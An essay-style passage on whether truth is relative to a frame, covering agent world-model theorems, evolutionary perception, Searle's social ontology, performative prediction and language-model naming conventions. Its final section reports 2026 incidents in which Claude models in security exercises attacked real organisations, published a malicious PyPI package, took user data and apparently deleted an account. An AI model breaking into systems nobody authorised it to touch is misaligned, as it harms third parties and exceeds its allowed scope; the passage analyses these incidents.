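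### What a competent agent must have learned

It is less clear that success shows a frame to be right. Shear's purpose test would approve of a frog's vision, although the frog can't tell a fly from any other small, dark, moving object. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

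- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.
- The agent's goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the stairs, then the exit", or alternatives between such sequences.
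- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, and the error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a worn door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must aim for either at most r openings in 100 pushes or more than r. A competent agent will choose the first if r is well above 70 and the second if r is well below 70, so we can estimate roughly how often the door opens from the value of r at which the agent switches.

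For an agent that handles 101 subgoals with a δ of 10%, the estimate of P must be within 0.075 of the truth when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, so an agent could meet this standard and still treat a fire that has a 1% chance of happening as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to have learned any of these probabilities.

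The result doesn't seem to depend entirely on the strong assumption about success. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers' agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

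Richens and colleagues don't claim that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. They also consider an agent that acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure recovers that model. Someone who applied the procedure without checking whether the agent reached its goals would learn what the agent took its environment to be like, but not whether the agent was right.

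However, the theorist chooses the states, and the goals are defined in terms of them. If the states distinguish drills from fires, competence requires accurate probabilities for both, but if they include only "alarm", the theorem gives no guarantee about fires. The theorem therefore connects success with the truth of claims in a particular vocabulary, but doesn't show that the vocabulary is the right one.

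### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a nearly opposite conclusion from evolution. He argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, so we have no reason to think we see the world as it is. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) repeats his comparison of perception to a computer desktop, whose icons let people use files without seeing their true nature.

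His group's evidence includes simulations, summarised in *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), in which agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to how resources were actually distributed. It also includes the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem, which compares an animal that uses its senses only to maximise its payoff with one that first works out the most probable state of the world. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), the theorem shows that the first always drives the second to extinction.

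For example, suppose water comes in four equally common levels, 1 to 4. An animal gains 10 points at levels 2 and 3 but nothing at levels 1 and 4, where it would die of thirst or drown. Its senses can send only two signals. If they separate low water (1 or 2) from high water (3 or 4), the animal gains an average of 5 points with either signal, so the signals don't help it choose between two territories. If they separate the middle levels from the extremes, the animal can choose a good territory whenever there is one, and its average gain rises to 7.5 points.

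But the second animal's signal for "good" occurs exactly when the water is at level 2 or 3, so the animal doesn't perceive anything false. The two animals divide the same four possibilities into different cells, and selection favours the division that suits the task. This example supports Hoffman's view that evolution shapes the vocabulary of perception to fit our needs, but not his view that perception misrepresents the world.

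The example also depends on the animal having only one need. Suppose the payoff equals the water level. The signals for middle and extreme levels are then useless, because both have an average payoff of 2.5, while the signals for low and high water average 1.5 and 3.5. An animal whose needs varied between the two cases would do best if it could distinguish all four levels. In a 2022 paper cited in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026), Berke and colleagues make this kind of objection, arguing that flexible goals require truthful perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly concludes that "fitness needs truth" in the perception of space. Hoffman's result concerns success at a single task, so it is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns success at many.

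*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the Fitness Beats Truth theorem is circular, because it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. This seems too harsh, because it isn't obvious that an accurate perceiver would lose. But the theorem doesn't explain how an animal could detect payoffs without detecting something about the water.

*Evolving useful delusions* (2014) gives Hoffman better support. In its simulations, agents misperceive the payoffs of a game and cooperate as a result. These false beliefs persist because they benefit the group, even though an agent that began to perceive the payoffs accurately could exploit its neighbours and do better in the short term. So even lasting success at one kind of task doesn't guarantee true beliefs. The result doesn't support frame relativity, however, since the researchers can call the perceptions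 false only because the game has actual payoffs.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the connection between success and accurate models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next direction without access to the real map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

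The networks did extremely well by ordinary measures. Their top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves are weak evidence of a good model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

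They therefore introduced two further tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the network should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. They also forced the networks to take random detours. The test scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give the share of routes that stayed on real streets.

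| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's model of the city was incoherent.

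Later work has shown that a network's training affects the map it forms. The network in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) learned from the same kind of taxi data by a different method, and the map reconstructed from it was more consistent with the real streets. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found that networks trained on random exploration of a grid developed a map-like representation, while those trained on the best routes did not.

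Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the original conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test for streets, they activated the network's representation of one intersection, gave it a move, and recorded which other intersections' representations grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also used the map. The researchers changed its internal representation of its position to an intersection beside the destination and checked whether its next move would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

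The network made errors because, on long and unusual routes, the signal for its current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered. It then made turns that would have been legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal prevented many of these errors. The researchers also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had failed the test on 94 of them, but in every pair it represented both routes as ending at the right intersection.

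So Vafa and colleagues were right that the network was unreliable but apparently wrong about the reason, at least for random walks. Beckmann and colleagues' analysis doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes also had good maps. The dispute shows that an observer's verdict on an agent's model can be corrected. Both teams compared the network with the same street map, and Beckmann's team corrected Vafa's by intervening inside the network, not by adopting a different standard of truth.

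### Orbits without the law of gravitation

In a second experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law:

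F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them.

They trained the network further on some examples of the correct forces, had it predict others, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses gave Newton's law every time.

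The network may still have learned something general about orbits, even though it failed to learn Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had coded positions. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it never fully learned how the symbols were arranged. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

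A network that could use only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly, with a fit of 0.999 out of 1. One that could use 100 positions represented the force less well, at about 0.9, but represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse with a fit of 0.998, so it had learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's. It also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

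For one planet orbiting a fixed sun of known mass, the two descriptions are equally true, and an astronomer can calculate the force per unit of mass from the ellipse and the planet's position on it. If a second large planet pulled the first off its ellipse, Newton's law would still apply, but a single fixed ellipse would no longer fit the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which had learned forces would therefore perform better in unfamiliar situations, though their experiments don't test this.

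### Testing claims and testing vocabularies

These tests apply most directly to situation claims. The alternating results are evidence against the claim that the tosses are independent, and a taxi route along a street that doesn't exist is wrong no matter who checks it. A vocabulary makes no predictions by itself, so nobody can test it this way.

We can still find evidence that a vocabulary is too coarse. Suppose a theorist describes the coin as having only one state, "ready to toss". The next result is heads half the time, but anyone who remembers the previous result can predict it with certainty. If the theorist replaces that state with two, "last result heads" and "last result tails", the probability of heads becomes 0 in one and 1 in the other. In general, a vocabulary leaves out something relevant if two situations fit the same description, the agent does the same thing in both, and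 what happens next depends on a difference that the description omits. Richens and colleagues assume that their states omit nothing of this kind, so an observer's vocabulary can be tested in the same way as an agent's.

Predictive success can't single out one vocabulary, since we can accurately predict a single planet's motion using either ellipses or forces. It can show only that a vocabulary is good enough for the tasks someone has tried.

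An observer also has to choose what to look for inside an agent. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a model the researcher specifies in advance, and Liu and colleagues say much the same about theirs. If Liu and colleagues had looked only for forces, they would have found a mediocre representation of Newton's physics in the network with the longer memory and missed an almost perfect representation of Kepler's.

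## Situations that are partly made by how they are framed

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail. Prices, permissions and borders also depend on what people think, whereas the streets of Manhattan stay where they are whatever a network predicts about them. Social facts therefore look like the best case for frame relativity. If enough people share a frame, their sharing it seems to make it true, and a group with a different frame would have made a different claim true.

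However, these claims would support frame relativity only if their truth varied with the person judging them, not just with the beliefs of the people they are about.

### The Thomas theorem

In 1928 the sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." This became known as the Thomas theorem. Defining a situation, in their sense, roughly means making a situation claim about it.

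Their example was a prisoner who had killed several people for talking to themselves in the street. He saw their lips move and imagined they were insulting him. The deaths were real consequences of his belief, but nobody had insulted him. The theorem is about the consequences of beliefs, and false beliefs have consequences too. The office worker stayed at her desk because she believed the alarm was a drill, but her belief didn't change the fact that there was a fire.

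### A run on a bank

Some beliefs come true because people act on them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) uses the title phrase for a false definition of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagines a flourishing bank in 1932 that collapses after a rumour spreads that it is insolvent and depositors queue for their money.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with equal deposits. It has lent out much of their money and can repay only 60 of them this week. Five depositors need cash whatever they believe about the bank, and another five are abroad and can't withdraw.

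- If everyone thinks the bank is sound, 5 people withdraw and it survives.
- If everyone thinks it is failing, 95 people try to withdraw and it fails.

Each frame is true when everyone shares it, but a lone dissenter is wrong in both cases. One nervous depositor can raise the number of withdrawals to at most 6 when everyone else trusts the bank, and one calm depositor can reduce it to no fewer than 94 during a run.

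A majority can be wrong too. If k depositors expect the bank to fail, and they are spread evenly among the hundred, about 5 + 0.9k people will try to withdraw. That number exceeds 60 only when k is at least 62. If 55 depositors expect the bank to fail, it survives, and most of its depositors are mistaken.

The truth of "the bank will fail this week" depends on how many depositors believe it, but it is equally true or false for a depositor who believes it, one who doesn't, and an inspector who has no account there. If the bank fails, a depositor who expected it to survive can't withdraw his money either, so the claim is not true only relative to a frame.

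Merton says that the rumour of the bank's insolvency was false on the morning it spread, and the later collapse does not change that. He warns of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the collapse as proof that he was right all along. To see the mistake, an observer has to ask what would have happened without the rumour.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded black workers from their unions on the grounds that black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of black workers who were shut out of the unions and many jobs then went to work for employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists predicted the strikebreaking correctly but were wrong about its cause. Merton points out that it virtually disappeared in industries where unions began admitting black workers. Acting on a frame can therefore produce evidence for it even when the frame explains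 that evidence wrongly.

### How a habit becomes an institution

In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann described how people come to experience their own arrangements as facts. They distinguished three processes:

- Externalisation: people act together and fall into habits.
- Objectivation: the habits come to seem like facts that exist apart from anyone's choices.
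- Internalisation: newcomers learn these facts and take them for granted.

Suppose two colleagues in a new office develop a habit for fire drills, where whoever sits nearest the stairs checks the toilets. They remember starting it and could drop it tomorrow. Someone who joins a year later hears only that this is the procedure. She can't end it by ignoring it, because her colleagues will ask why nobody checked the toilets.

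Berger and Luckmann call something real if people recognise it as independent of their own will, and they say that what is real to a Tibetan monk may not be real to an American businessman. They want to explain how a society comes to take something for granted as knowledge. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether that supposed knowledge is valid, so they are not endorsing frame relativity, although their example sounds like it.

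The same process can spread false beliefs. Her colleagues might also teach the newcomer that the lifts are safe in a fire. That would still be false if everyone in the office were taught it, whereas teaching everyone the rule about the toilets does make checking them somebody's job. We need an account of which facts acceptance can create.

### Searle on money and other statuses

The philosopher John Searle gave an influential one. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, asks how it can be an objective fact that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill if it is one only because people think so. He answers that "objective" has two senses:

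- A claim is epistemically objective if its truth or falsity doesn't depend on observers' attitudes. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is not.
- A thing is ontologically objective if its existence doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or feelings. Mountains are ontologically objective, but pains are not.

Money depends on people's attitudes to exist, but the claim that this piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill is still epistemically objective, and anyone who denies it is mistaken.

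Searle calls facts about money "observer-relative". The observers are the people who buy and sell things, whose attitudes keep money in existence, not whoever happens to be judging. A visitor who has never heard of dollars and mistakes a bill for a bookmark does not make it worthless. Searle adds that the buyers' and sellers' attitudes are themselves observer-independent, since people have them whether or not anyone else thinks they do.

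Searle explains how acceptance creates such facts with a story about a wall. A community builds a wall around its homes, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over time it decays into a line of stones, but people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones now have what Searle calls a status function, a function they can perform only because people collectively accept that the stones have a certain status.

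Many status functions follow rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". These rules can build on each other. For example, certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as entering into a contract. People can also create a status without an existing rule. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the example of a group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives, and so treats her as the boss.

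He also describes declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. For example, a chair adjourns a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned". This situation claim seems to make itself true, but only because the others accept the chair's authority. If a passer-by said the same words, the meeting would continue.

### Permission and authorisation

Status functions give people what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. His general formula is

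We accept (S has power (S does A)).

For example, the people in an office accept that the fire officer has the power to order them out.

Permission differs from physical ability. A contractor who finds a server room unlocked can go in, but he can't tell from the lock whether he is allowed to. A badge is evidence of permission, and Searle calls such things status indicators. But a thief with a stolen badge doesn't have permission, and an employee who left her badge at home still does.

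The contractor's belief that he may enter is true only if someone with the power to authorise him has done so, directly or through a general rule. Believing that he is authorised doesn't make him so. Nor did an AI model gain authorisation in 2026 by believing that a real company was in scope for a security test. If a manager's ambiguous email misled the contractor, his belief is still false, though it may be reasonable.

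The people who grant a status can also be wrong about the reasons for granting it. Khalidi's *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015) considers officials who decide whether someone is a permanent resident of a country. If they reject an applicant because they wrongly believe she has a criminal record, their decision usually still determines her status. An observer can consistently say that she isn't a permanent resident and that the officials made a mistake.

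Flynn's *A Realer Institutional Reality* discusses the common objection that collective acceptance can't account for dissenters. A tenant may think that private ownership of land is illegitimate, but he still owes rent. Searle could reply that other people's acceptance is enough to make the landlord the owner. Flynn adds that institutions often also depend on shared beliefs that justify them. The tenant can reject the justification while admitting that the landlord owns the house.

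Miller objects in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* that Searle makes even human rights and moral duties depend on acceptance. In a society that accepted slavery, it would then be true that slaves had no right to freedom. That may correctly describe the society's laws, but people who condemn those laws appeal to a right they think exists whether or not the society accepts it. Searle's account is therefore more convincing for an employer's permission to enter a room than for moral permission.

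### What a community cannot be wrong about

If a community's acceptance creates its institutions, there should be some limit to how wrong the community can be about them. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that if a community collectively accepts that anything meeting conditions C belongs to an institutional kind K, then anything that meets C does belong to K.

Suppose everyone at a company accepts that any alarm the safety manager schedules as an exercise is a drill. They can't later discover that the alarms he scheduled were never drills, because their rule determines what counts as a drill. But chemists could discover that some metal everyone had called gold was not gold, because gold has a nature that doesn't depend on what people call gold.

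Thomasson sets several limits on this protection:

- It covers only the conditions that the community accepts as sufficient. Its other beliefs about the institution can be false, including beliefs about what is necessary.
- It does not cover beliefs about where the institution came from. People may believe that God made someone king when in fact their own acceptance did.
- It belongs to the community as a whole, so an individual member may still be wrong.
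- It applies only to a community's own institutions. Outsiders can be completely wrong about them and have to investigate them as they would a natural kind.

The community can also apply its rule to the wrong cases. If everyone in the building mistakenly believed that the safety manager had scheduled Tuesday's alarm, they would all be wrong to call it a drill. The office worker made this kind of mistake.

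An anthropologist who wants to know whether cowry shells are money in another society has to find out what that society accepts. This counts against the view that truth is relative to the judge's frame, because on that view she could decide by her own standards. The society's members help make it true that the shells are money and she does not, but the claim has the same truth value for her as for them.

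### Recessions, wars and cocktail parties

Some social facts don't require anyone to believe in them. An economy can be in recession even if nobody thinks it is. Khalidi notes that Thomasson made this point in other work. Searle later accepted it, but described recessions as "systematic fallouts" of facts that people do have to accept. Modern recessions couldn't happen without money, for example.

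Khalidi sorts social kinds by asking whether people must have attitudes towards the kind itself, and whether they must regard each instance as belonging to it.

| Examples | Attitudes towards the kind? | Attitudes towards each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | Not needed | Not needed |
| Money, war | Needed | Not needed |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Needed | Needed |

A ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is money, although nobody has ever thought about it. Khalidi argues that a border conflict might similarly have been a war even if nobody considered it one at the time. Historians could judge this by how many troops were involved, how many people died and how long the fighting lasted.

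Searle argues that an event is a war only if people think it is one. He says that a cocktail party in Paris that got out of hand and caused more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz would still not be a war. Khalidi replies that it might not be a cocktail party either, since a bystander or a judge could correctly call it a brawl even if every guest disagreed. Khalidi seems to be right, because whether people are brawling depends mostly on what they are doing to each other.

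Recessions and racism are also cases where an outsider's vocabulary can be better than the participants' own. An economist may be right that a country was in recession a century before anyone had the concept.

### Looping kinds

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for how some classifications change the people they describe and are then revised in turn. People can learn how others classify them and behave differently as a result, whereas a comet's orbit is not affected by astronomers' predictions. The old description may then no longer fit the people, so experts revise it, and people respond to the revision.

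One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality disorder. When the diagnosis became popular in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade many had more than a dozen. Hacking argued that patients and therapists had learned from published descriptions what to expect, and that the patients' behaviour had changed to match.

Looping differs from the way money depends on acceptance. The diagnosis affected the patients through a series of causes, including books, television and therapy, and it would not have affected a patient who encountered none of them. The bank run also depended on such causes, since the depositors' beliefs would have done no harm if a snowstorm had kept them all at home. But a twenty-dollar bill is money once people accept the rule that makes it money, and nothing further has to happen to it.

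Looping can make a doctor's description true in one decade and false in the next, partly because she published it. Its truth then depends on the time it describes, but two doctors who describe how patients behaved in the same year can still check each other's claims against the same records.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a lender that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Popper had earlier called something similar the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

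Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an outcome Z. There are then two ways for a model to be good:

- A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model would predict the outcomes it produces any better. Formally, θ = θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θₛ).
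- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if its loss on the outcomes it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss on the outcomes that model would produce. Formally, θ = θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

A stable model fits the outcomes it helps produce, but it may not be the best model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formula works for an imaginary lender. Suppose the lender sorts borrowers into two equal groups and gives each group a score, its estimate of their chance of defaulting. If both scores were 50%, the default rate would be 62% in the riskier group and 38% in the safer group. Each percentage point added to a group's score raises that group's default rate by a quarter of a point. The two scores always average 50%.

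| Model | Score for riskier group | Defaults in riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The stable score exactly matches the default rate that results from using it. The optimal score overstates the default rate by six points, yet has a smaller average error because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to guess. "Optimal" refers only to the size of the error, and borrowers in the riskier group would certainly prefer a lower score.

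A lender can reach the stable score by repeatedly updating its model. If it starts with a score of 62%, 65% of the riskier group will default. If it then adopts 65% as its score, 65.75% will default, and further updates will bring the score closer to 66%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining reaches a stable model when the loss function is suitably well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model.

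When outcomes respond strongly to predictions, retraining may never reach a stable prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions epidemic forecasts, which can look wrong because they prompted people to stop the epidemic. (Merton called predictions that make themselves false "suicidal" prophecies.) Suppose there would be 10,000 cases if nobody acted, and people prevent one case for every case forecast. A forecast of 10,000 would lead to no cases, and a forecast of zero would lead to 10,000, so a forecaster who always predicted the last outbreak's total would alternate between the two forever. Only a forecast of 5,000 would come true. However, "there will be 10,000 cases if nobody acts" would be correct throughout.

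*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it produces cannot show that it is suboptimal. This is a precise version of Merton's reign of error. Each year's defaults match the 66% score that the lender's stable model gives the riskier group, so the lender may conclude that the group would default at that rate however it treated them. It could discover its mistake by giving some of those borrowers a different score, just as the unions' critics could compare industries that admitted black workers with industries that did not.

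Two predictions about the bank with 100 depositors are stable, "it will survive" and "it will fail". Each is perfectly accurate if everyone believes it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The depositors have a reason to prefer survival because they all want to keep their money.

### Naming conventions among language models

Groups of AI systems can also create social facts. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether copies of a language model would settle on a shared name for something without central direction. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024.

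Most of the populations had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, the researchers paired two agents at random and had each choose a name from a list of ten letters, shown in random order. Each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and scores from its last five interactions. The researchers didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a population or how they were paired.

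At first the agents rarely matched, but every population came to agree on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by the 15th round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations also reached agreement with up to 200 agents and with lists of up to 26 letters. Larger populations took about as many rounds as smaller ones.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents without any memory showed no detectable preference. In one test with Llama 3.1, the only options were Q and M, and agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, consistent with chance. By the third interaction, a bias had appeared. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An observer who tested only single agents in their first interaction would have missed this bias,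 because it depended on the agents' earlier interactions with each other.

No letter is the correct name in advance, just as no vocabulary is true. But the claim "M is the name this population uses" can be true or false. It is false at the start, when there is no convention, and true once the agents consistently choose M. An agent's belief about the convention is true if it matches how the other agents are disposed to choose. If 23 agents have settled on M, the remaining agent can't make Q the convention by believing in it, and will lose 50 points every time it plays Q. The researchers never play the game, but they can identify the convention from the record of choices.

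It is less clear that the agents had any beliefs about a convention. They had no information about a wider population, so each needed only to predict its next partner's choice. The convention could exist without any agent representing it, which makes it more like a recession than like money, so the experiment doesn't show language models collectively accepting a status in Searle's sense. A permission would require more than matching choices, because a person who lacks permission has a reason to stay out even if everyone else goes in.

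Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. One convention among Llama 2 agents lasted until 67% of the population opposed it, while Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker of two conventions abandoned it without any opposition. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, a single opposing agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention, and the name in use changed from Q to M. "M is the name we use" went from false to true even though the agent that always played M did nothing differently, because the sentence's truth depended on what the rest of the population did.

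## AI agents that took the real internet for a simulation

In the naming game, an agent that was wrong about the convention lost only points. In 2026, several Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation and broke into organisations' systems. Anthropic, which makes the models, published two accounts of what the models had believed, six weeks apart.

### Four security exercises

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three incidents, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) adds a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could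 reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The instructions didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
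- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for another and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated third party.
- Opus 4.7, an older model, found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and apparently deleted a user's account.
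- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

Neither company knew about the open connection until late July, when Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs. The false claim came from the models' instructions, so the observers had believed it first, and they corrected their mistake by checking the records. Anthropic's search missed some runs with internet access, so Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and found no other cases as serious.

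### What each model thought was going on

Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its original target was fictional, but when it reached the real internet, it kept calling everything there "simulated". When it met PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it concluded this because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the calendar showed 2026. Both reasons probably reflect its training data more than its surroundings, since any correct date will look wrong to a model trained on older text. Later, when security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took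 them for scripted actors in the exercise.

After its target disappeared, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words) testing and deliberating over whether it was in a simulation. It found a genuine certificate, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came too quickly to have crossed the internet. It decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors. About 600 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

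Opus 4.7 recognised that the website and its users were real. It thought the company was in scope because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic later questioned the model at points during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. The claim of authorisation was also false, because nobody with the power to authorise the attack had done so.

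The office worker assumed that "drill" and "fire" can't both apply to one morning. Mythos 5 and the internal model seem to have made a similar assumption. They were in an exercise, and the systems they attacked were also real. They asked whether the whole environment was real or simulated, so they took signs that the company was fictional as evidence that the internet was simulated too. A vocabulary for classifying each system separately would have prevented this. Opus 4.7 had a category for real systems that were part of the exercise, but it put the wrong company in that category. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated either, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise.

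### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of reality, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each output from the run without the preceding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as belonging to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

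The internal model showed a smaller gap. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from its deliberation to be real. The model itself had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Anthropic concludes that both models were biased in how they read the evidence.

The comparison is between answers to a question and unprompted remarks. The outputs on which Mythos 5 took no position explain little of the gap, because excluding that 27% raises its figure only from about 1% to 1.5%. It is less clear what the 72% measures. When Mythos 5 mentions "the sim's crypto processor" in passing, it is using a label it settled on earlier and may not have considered whether the latest output was real. The 72% could therefore reflect one early mistake and repeated use of the same label, rather than a separate misjudgement each time. The internal model's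 figures are easier to interpret because that model was trying to decide whether the internet was real.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5, in context, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of its answers. The rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of almost 1,900, and it was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400. So Mythos 5 also tended to deny that anything was real when asked, although asking about the effects of its actions is not quite the same as asking about one output. Near action 1,690, the system replaced much of the earlier text with a summary to save space, and the rate jumped to about 40% even though the internet hadn't changed.

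The separate instances also lacked the context that made "simulation" a reasonable starting assumption. As Anthropic noted in July, designers of these exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. Similarly, someone who sees a photograph of a burning kitchen will say there is a fire, but an employee who has heard that a film crew is using the kitchen should want more evidence before agreeing.

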